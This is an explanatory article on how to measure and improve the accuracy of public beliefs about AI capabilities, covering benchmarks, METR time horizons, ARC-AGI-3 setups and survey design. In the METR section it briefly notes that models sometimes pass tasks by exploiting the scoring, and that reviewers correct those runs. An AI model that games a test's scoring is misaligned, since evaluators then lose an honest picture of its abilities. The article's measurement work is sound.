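# How accurate are public beliefs about what AI can do, and how to measure and improve them

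## What counts as an accurate belief about AI capabilities

Public beliefs about AI capabilities are what people think artificial intelligence systems can do now and will be able to do within the next few years. In August 2026 a billion people a week used ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). The large international polls mostly record whether people feel hopeful, nervous or trusting about AI. To find out whether people are right about AI, a researcher also needs facts to compare their answers with, and those facts are harder to state than they seem.

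The accurate answer to a survey question about AI can change within months. In September 2025, the best model on ClockBench, a test of telling the time from pictures of clocks with hands, got 13.3% right, as the news site The Decoder reported in *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. A few months later, the top score was 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. A respondent who said that AI can't read such clocks would have been right in September but would have had a much weaker case after the top score rose.

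The choice of pictures matters as much as the date. The Decoder cites a Chinese study, a year older than ClockBench, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 54.8% on reading dashboards, including clocks and gauges. That test was easier than ClockBench; GPT-4o was no better at reading images than the later models. All of these scores are also for strong systems. Someone who tried the same task on a weaker one would have formed a lower opinion of AI, though it would have been correct about that product.

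A capability is what an AI system can do on a stated kind of task, at a stated success rate, under stated conditions. A belief about it is accurate if it matches the facts on the day the person holds it. The pollster's question would have a definite answer if it were worded like this: "Shown 100 pictures of clocks with hands, how many would the best AI model available today read correctly?" A question about near-term capability, meaning what AI systems will be able to do within about five years of the interview, needs the same detail plus a deadline.

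### Benchmarks, frontier models and the free tier

ClockBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark score depends on the test setup as well as the model, so anyone who concludes from a single score that AI can or cannot do something implicitly assumes a particular setup. For example, ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player must work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a setup where it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from step to step.

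Astra was a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, when it came out in September 2026. Frontier models are not always open to the public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations at first, with paying customers to follow within days. Most people who have tried a chatbot once will have used the free tier, which is usually weaker or more limited. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show that in October 2026 ordinary chats ran on GPT-6 Luna for people who paid nothing and on GPT-6 Sol for most subscribers, while the "Pro" setting used Astra. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) described the previous version of Luna as the smallest model in its family.

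How much free users miss depends on the task. In OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with a factual error were 62% less common with the free model of August 2026 than with an older model, and 68% less common with the paid model. The two tiers are close on questions like these, but on other tasks they can be years apart, and users see little sign of this in the product. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in April 2026 that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, with knowledge ending in April 2024, although people expect the AI they can talk to to be the smartest one. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who noted that voice mode was fumbling simple questions in viral videos while the same company's best paid coding model could spend an hour reorganising an entire code base.

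### Strong at hard things, weak at easy ones

Even one model at one point in time is hard to sum up in a single judgment, because its abilities don't follow the order of difficulty that people are used to. Researchers call this uneven capability the "jagged frontier", and *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) repeats the attribution of a related phrase, "jagged intelligence", to Karpathy. The term "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment with 758 consultants, which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes. Using a model greatly improved the consultants' work on tasks within the model's abilities, but made it worse on a task that was about as hard but outside them.

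A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, shows the same pattern. OpenAI reports that it scores 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. *TuringSpace* (2026) found that the same model solved 74.1% of interactive spatial puzzles of the kind websites use to keep out bots, while people solved 94.1%. The model solved only 52.0% of the puzzles that combine space with time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is the most careful measurement of how well models answer simple questions. It tested 18 models on 544 questions, which come in groups of four near-copies. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions correctly four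 times each, sixteen correct answers in all, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. On this stricter measure, scores for twelve leading and "fast-tier" models ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. People who answered one question from each group got 90.8% right.

On a single try, the best models can do these simple tasks somewhat more often than a person can, but they do not succeed on every try. Two features of the design affect how well these figures generalize. The team kept only questions that at least one model had failed while the questions were being written, so models should make fewer errors on ordinary easy questions. It also dropped questions that more than one in four people got wrong, which raises the human scores, and it did not ask the humans to answer sixteen times.

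*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), a study across 55 benchmarks, found that all six models it covered were strong at recognising and counting objects and at reading text in images, though their spatial reasoning was less even. It would therefore be just as wrong to conclude that AI "cannot see". This unevenness makes it unreliable to infer one AI ability from another, as people do with each other. Someone who hears that a person won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can safely assume that the person can read a clock, but Stanford HAI reports a gold-medal score for Google's Gemini Deep Think alongside the 50.1% on clock faces.

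### Five beliefs that polls mix

Polls about AI often mix several kinds of belief, either across questions or within a single one. Researchers can check only some of these kinds for accuracy.

| The belief is about | Example question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Of 100 pictures of clocks with hands, how many would the best model available today read correctly? | A test with a date on it |
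| How AI works | Does a chatbot compose its answers piece by piece, or fetch ready-made ones from a store? | A technical description of the system |
| How fast AI is improving | How many of the 100 clocks will the best model read correctly two years from now? | The same test, two years on |
| What AI will do to society | Over the next 20 years, will AI lead to more jobs, fewer, or about the same number? | Economic data, much later, and an argument about causes |
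| Whether one likes AI | Do products that use AI make you nervous? | Nobody but the respondent |

A person can be right about one aspect of AI and wrong about another. Someone may know that a language model produces text by predicting what comes next, but wrongly conclude that it can only repeat what it has read and so can't produce new mathematics, which the frontier models of 2026 can. Someone else may imagine the model as a filing cabinet of answers, yet know from daily use exactly which of his letters it drafts well. A person who watched a model misread clocks in September 2025 was right that it read them badly, but if he also predicted that models would take ten years to read half of them correctly, he was proved wrong within months. A nurse who hates AI may still know better than anyone else on her ward what the software can do.

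Real questionnaires can easily mix these kinds of belief. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compared 76 practitioners with 212 members of the public, and asked whether AI is capable of generating art, of being creative, and of thinking and being conscious, and then about its impact on society. The words "capable of" make the first few look like questions about capability, but no test settles whether AI is conscious, and the answer about art depends on what the respondent counts as art. The survey in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) pairs a forecast, that human doctors will still be better than AI at managing treatment in 10–20 years, with a preference, that one would rather have AI manage one's own treatment. A patient can expect AI to overtake doctors and still want a doctor. In the Ipsos poll that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reproduces,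 over half of respondents across 30 countries agreed with the statement "I have a good understanding of what artificial intelligence is", which measures their confidence in their understanding.

Broad questions about benefit are the least useful for measuring beliefs about AI capabilities. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 US adults whether they agreed with another Ipsos statement, that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and then used an AI interviewer to ask what they had in mind when they answered. Of those who thought only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Of those who also thought about society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. These figures do not prove that the frame caused the answer, because respondents chose their own frame and those already wary of AI may have been quicker to think of society. Either way, the percentage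 who agree with such a statement can't be used to measure what people think AI can do.

### Hype, doom, denial and normalcy

Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, offers a compact way to see why feelings and capability beliefs come apart. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts public talk about AI along three dimensions. Valence is how good or bad the speaker takes AI to be. Effectiveness is how powerful and reliable the speaker takes it to be. Trajectory is how fast the speaker expects it to improve, spread and change things. She then places four narratives common in American media:

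- **Hype** joins positive valence to strong effectiveness and a fast trajectory. Her examples include essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.
- **Doom** keeps the strength and the speed and turns the valence negative, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **Denial** is negative too, but holds that AI is weak and will improve slowly. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* is her main case.
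- **Normalcy** is neutral to positive, sees moderate effectiveness, and expects change over decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" gave it its name.

If a standard poll asked whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, a reader convinced by Yudkowsky and a reader convinced by Bender would both say "concerned". The poll puts them in the same category, even though they disagree almost completely about what AI can do and so cannot both be accurate. A third respondent might understand current systems exactly and be concerned for that reason. Concern is therefore not evidence of either ignorance or insight. Similarly, when experts are more optimistic than the public about jobs or medicine, the two groups differ in the impact they expect, not necessarily in what they believe AI can do.

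Morris's three dimensions are more secure than her verdicts on the four narratives. She holds that each exaggerates something, and a charge of exaggeration needs a known true value. For Denial's claims about present systems there is one, and her case is strong: she can point to coding tools in wide professional use, new mathematical results and security flaws that human experts had missed. (She also sees a conflict in saying both that AI does not work and that firms will adopt it too fast. There is none. A firm can replace its staff with a bad system.)

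For Doom, we have no known true value to compare beliefs with. Morris warns that Doom stories lead the public to overestimate "extremely low-probability events", just after reporting that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in the field, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or even 50%. Hinton may be badly wrong, but a pollster who marked a respondent down for saying 10% would be judging one opinion by another.

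Her treatment of Normalcy has a different problem. She defines trajectory as covering technical progress, adoption and impact, which can move at different speeds. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies heavily on slow adoption, but much of Morris's evidence against it is technical, such as the flaw-finding that led Anthropic to withhold its Mythos model, and her evidence on adoption comes largely from the software industry. Yet she argues against Hype that adoption will be slow, citing self-driving cars and shortages of chips. Measures of beliefs should therefore cover technical progress and adoption separately. Her definition of AI literacy also needs splitting, because she explains "how AI works" as what AI is capable of and where its limits lie, which merges the first two rows of the table above.

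### What mistakes cost

Overestimating AI harms users first. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were reliable, but Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* also found chatbots presenting outdated figures as current, and rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. Someone who trusts such an answer may miss a benefit they are entitled to, though Full Fact measured only the errors, not any resulting losses. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people also expect AI to help more than it does on simple tasks, and that they use it more than they predict. For example, 54% used it to find another word for "enjoy", though almost nobody had said they would. People who underestimate AI keep doing by hand what a free product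 would do well, and never learn where it could help.

A worker's career can depend on how accurate their beliefs about AI are. Morris worries that people who expect imminent abundance will change how they save, study or look for work, and that people who expect little change will put off retraining until they have little time left. She doesn't measure these harms, but the mechanism is clear enough, since both groups base their plans on when they expect AI to have major effects.

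Voters and officials make decisions that affect other people. An official who overrates a system may put it in charge of benefit claims that it usually handles well but sometimes gets wrong. One who underrates AI will write rules for last year's models, or leave a hospital's network open to attacks that software can now find without human help. Which error is worse depends on the decision. Because AI capabilities are so uneven, the same official can overrate AI on some tasks and underrate it on others.

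## Establishing what AI systems can do at a given date

To show that a voter or an official overrates AI, a researcher first needs an answer key, which is a dated list of correct answers for scoring survey responses. Most of the work in writing one goes into wording the claims. Two people can argue about whether AI can "write software", each with good examples, because they have different software in mind.

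A claim is ready for the answer key when it specifies the system, who has access to it, the task, the people it is compared with, the success rate, the tools allowed and the date.

### From a slogan to a scorable claim

The claim "AI can write software" is true if a ten-line script counts as software, and false if it means that a company no longer needs programmers. To make the claim specific enough to score, a researcher first picks a system and a date, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

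The entry next records who could use the model. Opus 4.6 was open to the public, so people could have learned what it does by using it. The entry for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, would include the subscription price of $20 a month that OpenAI's Noam Brown gave at its release in November 2026. If only the developer can run a model, the entry has to include that fact, because everyone else knows of the model only from reports.

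The task also needs to be narrower. A programmer's job includes finding out what the customer wants, and a model can be much worse at this than at programming. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user was asking for. The researcher might therefore limit the claim to self-contained tasks that have clear instructions and that a computer can mark as passed or failed.

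The human comparison fixes how hard the tasks are, for example an hour's work for a skilled programmer. It should add that the programmer is new to the project, since someone who already knew the code would finish sooner. With the tools and the success rate filled in, the claim reads:

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, could complete about 80% of self-contained software tasks that take a skilled programmer new to the project about an hour. It worked without human help and could run its own code.

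The survey question can be plainer than this, as long as the researcher knows which full claim it stands for.

### Time horizons

The evidence for that claim comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed at a given rate, such as 50% or 80%. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

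METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needed two hours and another eight, the task would count as four hours long (the square root of two times eight). Where METR has no reliable human time, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

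These lengths are rough. In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR calculated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four.

The model then attempts about 230 tasks, typically six to eight times each, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting the scoring, and correct those scores. Success gets rarer as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks to nearly 0% for very long ones:

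p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

t(p) = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Take an invented model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. Raising 0.25 to the power 1/0.6 gives about 0.099, and 12 hours times 0.099 is about 1.2 hours. The same calculation at other success rates gives:

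| Success rate required | Longest task the model "can do" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

One journalist could write that this model can do twelve-hour tasks and another that it can do one-hour tasks, and both would be describing the same curve. These numbers are close to METR's figures for Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. The "80%" and "about an hour" in the claim above come from the second figure.

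The bottom row of the table is the least reliable. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which is almost impossible under a logistic curve, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks. These failures also distort the other horizons. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the fitted curve became steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

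A success rate also doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across tasks. A model that passes half of its attempts might have an even chance on every task, or it might always pass half of the tasks and always fail the rest. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who gives such a model the same kind of task every week may see it always succeed or always fail, and will form beliefs about the model accordingly.

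### Where the measurement runs out

In March 2026, Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon that METR had measured, at 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the times humans take to complete them are more often guesses. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours.

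The estimate also depends heavily on which tasks METR includes. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects this is because a handful of the public tasks involve optimising code, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. Training on the public tasks could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

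On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, warns that measurement is becoming more difficult.

A researcher can still write good questions from uncertain measurements by setting the cut-off between right and wrong answers well outside the uncertain range. The claim that Opus 4.6 completes more than half of one-hour software tasks holds under all of these variations, but the same claim about ten-hour tasks does not, so the ten-hour claim should be left out of the answer key. If a model's estimated time horizon is above 16 hours, the key can count "longer than a working day" as correct, but it should not count 20 hours as right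 and 40 as wrong.

The claim must also be limited to software. METR found that horizons in other fields have grown similarly but differ greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. A respondent who says AI can't do an hour of a social worker's job is therefore not contradicting METR's findings.

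### One model, two scores

The test setup can change the result even when the model, task and date are fixed, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows a similar gap between setups. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 100.00% on 17 November 2026, a score it reached with an adapter that keeps its reasoning from one move to the next. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 70.3% on the standard setup.

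ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the test setup affects scores so much. The standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

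OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its own products do. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to make the comparison between models fair. The product's own settings are the better guide when a survey asks what people can get AI to do, but the setups should match when it asks which company's model is best. In this case, the choice of setup changes which model comes first. GPT-6.2 leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 100.00% to 97.72% on ARC Prize's list, but Fable leads by 81.2% to 70.3% on the standard setup.

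The list doesn't label the setup used for each score, so readers could wrongly credit the model with the whole rise in OpenAI's best score, from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September. The July score came from the standard setup, on which the September model scored 62.7%. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, makes the opposite mistake by giving all the credit to the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. The newer model must account for much of the gain, because GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% with similar settings, though on a different set of games.

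ARC-AGI-3 also shows why the key must specify which humans a model is compared with. The score measures how efficiently a player acts compared with a human baseline. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, so it excludes those who never did. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%, not the 100% that readers might expect when ARC Prize notes that people can solve every environment. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

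Tools can make comparisons between models and people unequal. In another run, ARC Prize let Astra write and execute code, and the model built a maze solver and a program that predicted how patrolling guards would move. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats that run as a result for the model and its tools together, and an answer key should record it the same way.

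### Benchmarks and real work

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most jobs, so an answer key built only from benchmarks will make AI look more useful than it is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures work that the company's researchers handed to AI agents. In October 2026, the agents completed without any help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The average covers very different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs checking on a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

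Under the time horizon formula, the invented model with a 12-hour horizon would complete about 75% of two-hour tasks and 66% of four-hour tasks in METR's suite. OpenAI's agents managed 46%, presumably with stronger models. METR's findings suggest some likely reasons for the gap. Real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, and models do worse on messier tasks. Models also score substantially lower when METR judges the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

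Unlike a benchmark score, the 46% success rate depends on which tasks OpenAI's researchers choose to hand over. If they learn what the agents are good at and delegate more of it, the rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. If they delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, the rate will understate the progress. OpenAI's earlier post from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, reports that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks, which suggests that the doubling since March, if anything, understates the improvement. The post also cautions that research as a whole probably isn't speeding up as fast as these figures.

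That September post also shows how a claim without a success rate can mislead. In it, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A reader could easily conclude that the system completes such tasks reliably, but a month later OpenAI's agents were failing at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The announcement is compatible with that failure rate, because a system that sometimes completes a task lasting several days fits the definition, but only the failure rate is precise enough for an answer key.

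Many people will never hand a whole task to an AI, but will want to know how much faster they could work with one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested a way to measure this. METR randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment removes the problem of people choosing their own tasks, but this was a pilot on a single task, and it compared two models, so it didn't measure how fast people would have been without AI.

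The key should keep these kinds of evidence in separate entries, because similar claims can be true for one kind and false for another. In October 2026, AI completed most two-hour software tasks on a standard test, but it did not complete most of the two-hour tasks that researchers at OpenAI gave it.

### When an answer expires

An entry about the best available model can go out of date in a day. On ARC Prize's list, the highest ARC-AGI-3 score was 7.78% until 24 July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. A statement that no model scored above 10% became false that day. By 2 September, the top score was 99.95%.

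An entry about a named model on a past date is safer than one about the best AI available, because later progress can't make it wrong. It may still need correcting. When METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, its estimates of recent models' 50% time horizons fell by up to 20%. Most surveys can't use such entries, because few respondents know one model from another. They will have to ask about the best AI available, or the best free one, and accept that the correct answers will go out of date.

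Claims that AI can't do something go out of date faster than claims that it can. Once a public model has done a task reliably, the claim that AI can do it normally stays true unless someone finds a fault in the test or the company withdraws the model. A claim that no model can do the task may become false with the next release. ARC Prize added six entries to its list between 5 and 20 November. If scores on a task are rising, it is sensible to rely on a "can't" entry for no more than a month, and the researcher should also check it on the first and last day of the survey.

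If the correct answer changes while the survey is running, the researcher can score each reply against the answer that was correct that day. If the date of the change is unclear, for instance because a company announced a result weeks before the public could use the model, it is better to drop the item. Old answer keys are worth keeping because researchers can use them to distinguish outdated answers from ones that were never correct.

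### Disputed claims and claims no test can settle

When experts disagree about a capability, the researcher should find out whether they dispute the result or the word used to describe it. After GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's Greg Brockman described it as artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the critic Gary Marcus (2026) disagreed, calling the ARC-AGI result "great and impressive" but no proof of AGI. ARC Prize, which published the score, doesn't claim that Astra is AGI either. None of them denies the score. The key can therefore include "What did Astra score on this test, in this setup?", but it can include "Is Astra AGI?" only if the question supplies a definition and a test that fits it.

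Marcus also raises the question of how robustly Astra can build working models of unfamiliar situations. This is a factual question that the score leaves open but further tests could answer. Until they do, the item belongs on a waiting list, because a majority vote among experts can't replace the missing result. The researcher can still ask the public the question and report how opinion is divided, without marking anyone wrong.

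Claims about "understanding" can often be turned into claims about behaviour. ARC Prize puts the word in quotation marks when it writes that a model "understands" the mechanics of a game, and then reports how many actions the model needs afterwards. A survey could ask whether AI can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game without instructions, a question that has a factual answer. Researchers should not report the results as beliefs about whether AI understands, since a respondent may accept that AI can do this and still deny that it understands the game.

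A question about whether AI is conscious can't be replaced with one about behaviour, because no behaviour that a test could record would settle the answer. Neither "yes" nor "no" can therefore count as an error. Researchers can instead ask whether scientists have an agreed test for consciousness in AI. Scientists don't, so a respondent who thinks they do is mistaken, whether or not that person believes AI is conscious.

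Some questions have more than one right answer. If a survey asks for the best ARC-AGI-3 score in late November 2026 without specifying the setup, both 81% and 100% are defensible, and the answer key should accept anything from one to the other. If it asks for Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon, any answer within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours should count. Researchers have to set these ranges before seeing the responses, so that they aren't tempted to adjust them to make the public look better or worse informed. A multiple-choice question isn't useful if the accepted range covers every option. For Opus 4.6, if the options are "under an hour", "one to five hours" and "more than five hours", only the last is correct. If they are "six hours", "twelve hours" and "two days", all three are acceptable, and the question should be dropped.

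## Writing survey questions and choosing whom to ask

Once the answer key is ready, a researcher needs questions that people understand and respondents who answer for themselves. A survey from August 2025 shows how hard it is to get the questions right. The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research put multiple-choice questions about AI to 2,301 US adults and made the full dataset public. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the data and reported these answers to four factual questions:

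| Question | Answer scored as correct | Main wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games: 5%; control robots: 5%; manage spreadsheets: 4% |
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote rules: 33%; people typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
| What is AI doing when it responds? | Guessing the next words from learned patterns: 28% | Looking up the exact answer in a database: 45%; following a script of prewritten responses: 21%; a person writes each answer: 6% |
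| What is a "hallucination"? | The AI makes something up: 51% | It creates images in its mind: 21%; too many questions overwhelm it: 18% |

The third question measures knowledge of how chatbots work rather than what they can do, and its keyed answer is debatable. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 65% of US adults at least sometimes see AI summaries when they search. One American interviewee in CNTI's *Chatbot Experience* described a chatbot as "just taking the information that's available on the web", and someone who believes this would probably choose the database answer. The keyed answer is still better, because a model that has searched the web still composes its reply piece by piece. But some people who know this may avoid the keyed answer because they think the word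 "guessing" undersells the result.

Regular users of AI did no better than everyone else on this question. Of these users, 27% chose the answer scored as correct and 44% chose the database answer. So researchers can't treat experience with chatbots as a sign that someone knows how chatbots work.

Mishra concludes from the question about hallucinations that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. But the question tests vocabulary. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case could easily pick the wrong answer if they have never heard the technical term. A better question would describe the behaviour without using the term.

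### Correcting for guessing

Some of the 28% will have picked the right answer by luck. The standard correction subtracts an estimate of the lucky guesses:

share who know = right − wrong/(options − 1) = 28% − 72%/3 = 4%

The formula assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly. Out of 100 respondents, 72 were wrong. If blind guessers spread evenly over four options, three quarters of them will be wrong, so 96 people guessed. Of these, 24 guessed correctly, which leaves 4 people who knew the answer.

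The correction can be large. *A Measurement Gap?* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) cites an earlier experiment on political knowledge in which it lowered the share of correct answers from 60.7% to 47.1%. If the other Searchlight questions also had four options, the correction would lower 86% to 81%, 51% to 35% and 39% to 19%.

However, the 4% estimate is not believable for the question about how AI responds. If everyone who answered wrongly had guessed blindly, about 24% of respondents would have chosen each wrong option, but the actual figures were 45%, 21% and 6%. Many of those who chose the database presumably found that answer plausible. The formula counts them as unlucky guessers and subtracts a proportionate number of supposed lucky guessers from the 28% who answered correctly.

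The least popular option, which 6% of respondents chose, gives a different estimate. If blind guessers spread evenly, at most 6% of respondents landed on each option by chance. Luck then accounts for at most 6 points of the 28% who answered correctly, so at least 22% of respondents had some reason for choosing the right answer. This estimate is rough too, since some people may have ruled out the human typist and guessed among the other three. The true share who had a reason could be anywhere from a few percent to 28%, and we can't narrow it down from the published answers. The four figures add up to 100%, so they leave no room for "don't know", and they don't separate firm beliefs from guesses.

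### Five ways to ask about one capability

Researchers can measure beliefs about AI capability with several question formats. The examples below are all about self-contained programming tasks that take a skilled person about an hour.

| Format | Example | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | "The best AI model available today can finish most of these tasks." | A few seconds per claim | Half of all blind guesses are right, and people who tend to agree do well on true claims |
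| "Can AI do this today?" | "Can AI write computer programs?" | A few seconds | Each respondent imagines a different product, task and success rate |
| Probability | "How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that the best model can finish most of these tasks?" | More time, and respondents who are at ease with percentages | Some people say 50% when they mean that they have no idea |
| Numerical estimate | "Out of 100 of these tasks, how many would the best model finish?" | A precise answer key | People choose round numbers, and those who are bad with numbers look badly informed about AI |
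| Prediction on screen | The respondent sees one task and says whether the model will pass | Many recorded runs of every task, and a longer interview | The result depends on which tasks the researcher picks |

The question "Can AI do this?" brings back every ambiguity the researcher removed when writing the answer key, but it is the most tempting one to ask because it sounds like ordinary speech.

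Answers to probability questions can be ambiguous. "80%" can express the respondent's confidence that AI can do the task at all, or her belief that it succeeds in four attempts out of five. Asking her to estimate a count of successes avoids this ambiguity. It also shows in which direction people are wrong and by how much, which a true/false question can't.

Showing the task on screen removes most doubt about what the question means. A respondent who sees a photograph of steaming coffee mugs, like the one in Google's test of simple questions, doesn't have to imagine what "counting objects" involves. The researcher has to run the model on the same picture many times. Yes/no predictions work best when the survey keeps only tasks that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

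The format works less well for long tasks. Respondents can grasp a photograph in seconds, but few could judge an hour-long programming task from a description on a phone. A survey limited to tasks that fit on a screen would leave out much of what frontier models do best. A sensible compromise is to ask for numerical estimates for most capabilities and show a few tasks on screen where a picture or a short text is enough.

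### "Don't know", agreement and self-assessment

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Jeffery Mondak and colleagues recommended leaving it out. In their view, cautious people choose it even when they have some idea of the answer, so they look less informed than bolder people who know no more.

The experiments mostly contradict Mondak. *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* found little evidence of partial knowledge behind "don't know" answers. *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option* (2021) confirmed this on two online platforms but not on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace where people do small paid jobs. Workers there did hide knowledge, apparently because years of quality checks had taught them to avoid mistakes. There is therefore a good case for offering a "don't know" option, but it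 is weaker for samples of people who take surveys for a living.

Pollsters seldom offer an explicit "don't know" or "not sure" option. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% had one, and about half of the factual questions had only two possible answers.

The share of people who answer "don't know" also indicates how confident the other respondents are. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) found that, across 161 questions asked between 1993 and 2019, this share explained about half of the variation in the others' confidence. If many respondents say "don't know" to a question about AI, the people who did answer are probably unsure as well. Asking about confidence directly is better, but this rule of thumb helps with older surveys that didn't ask about it.

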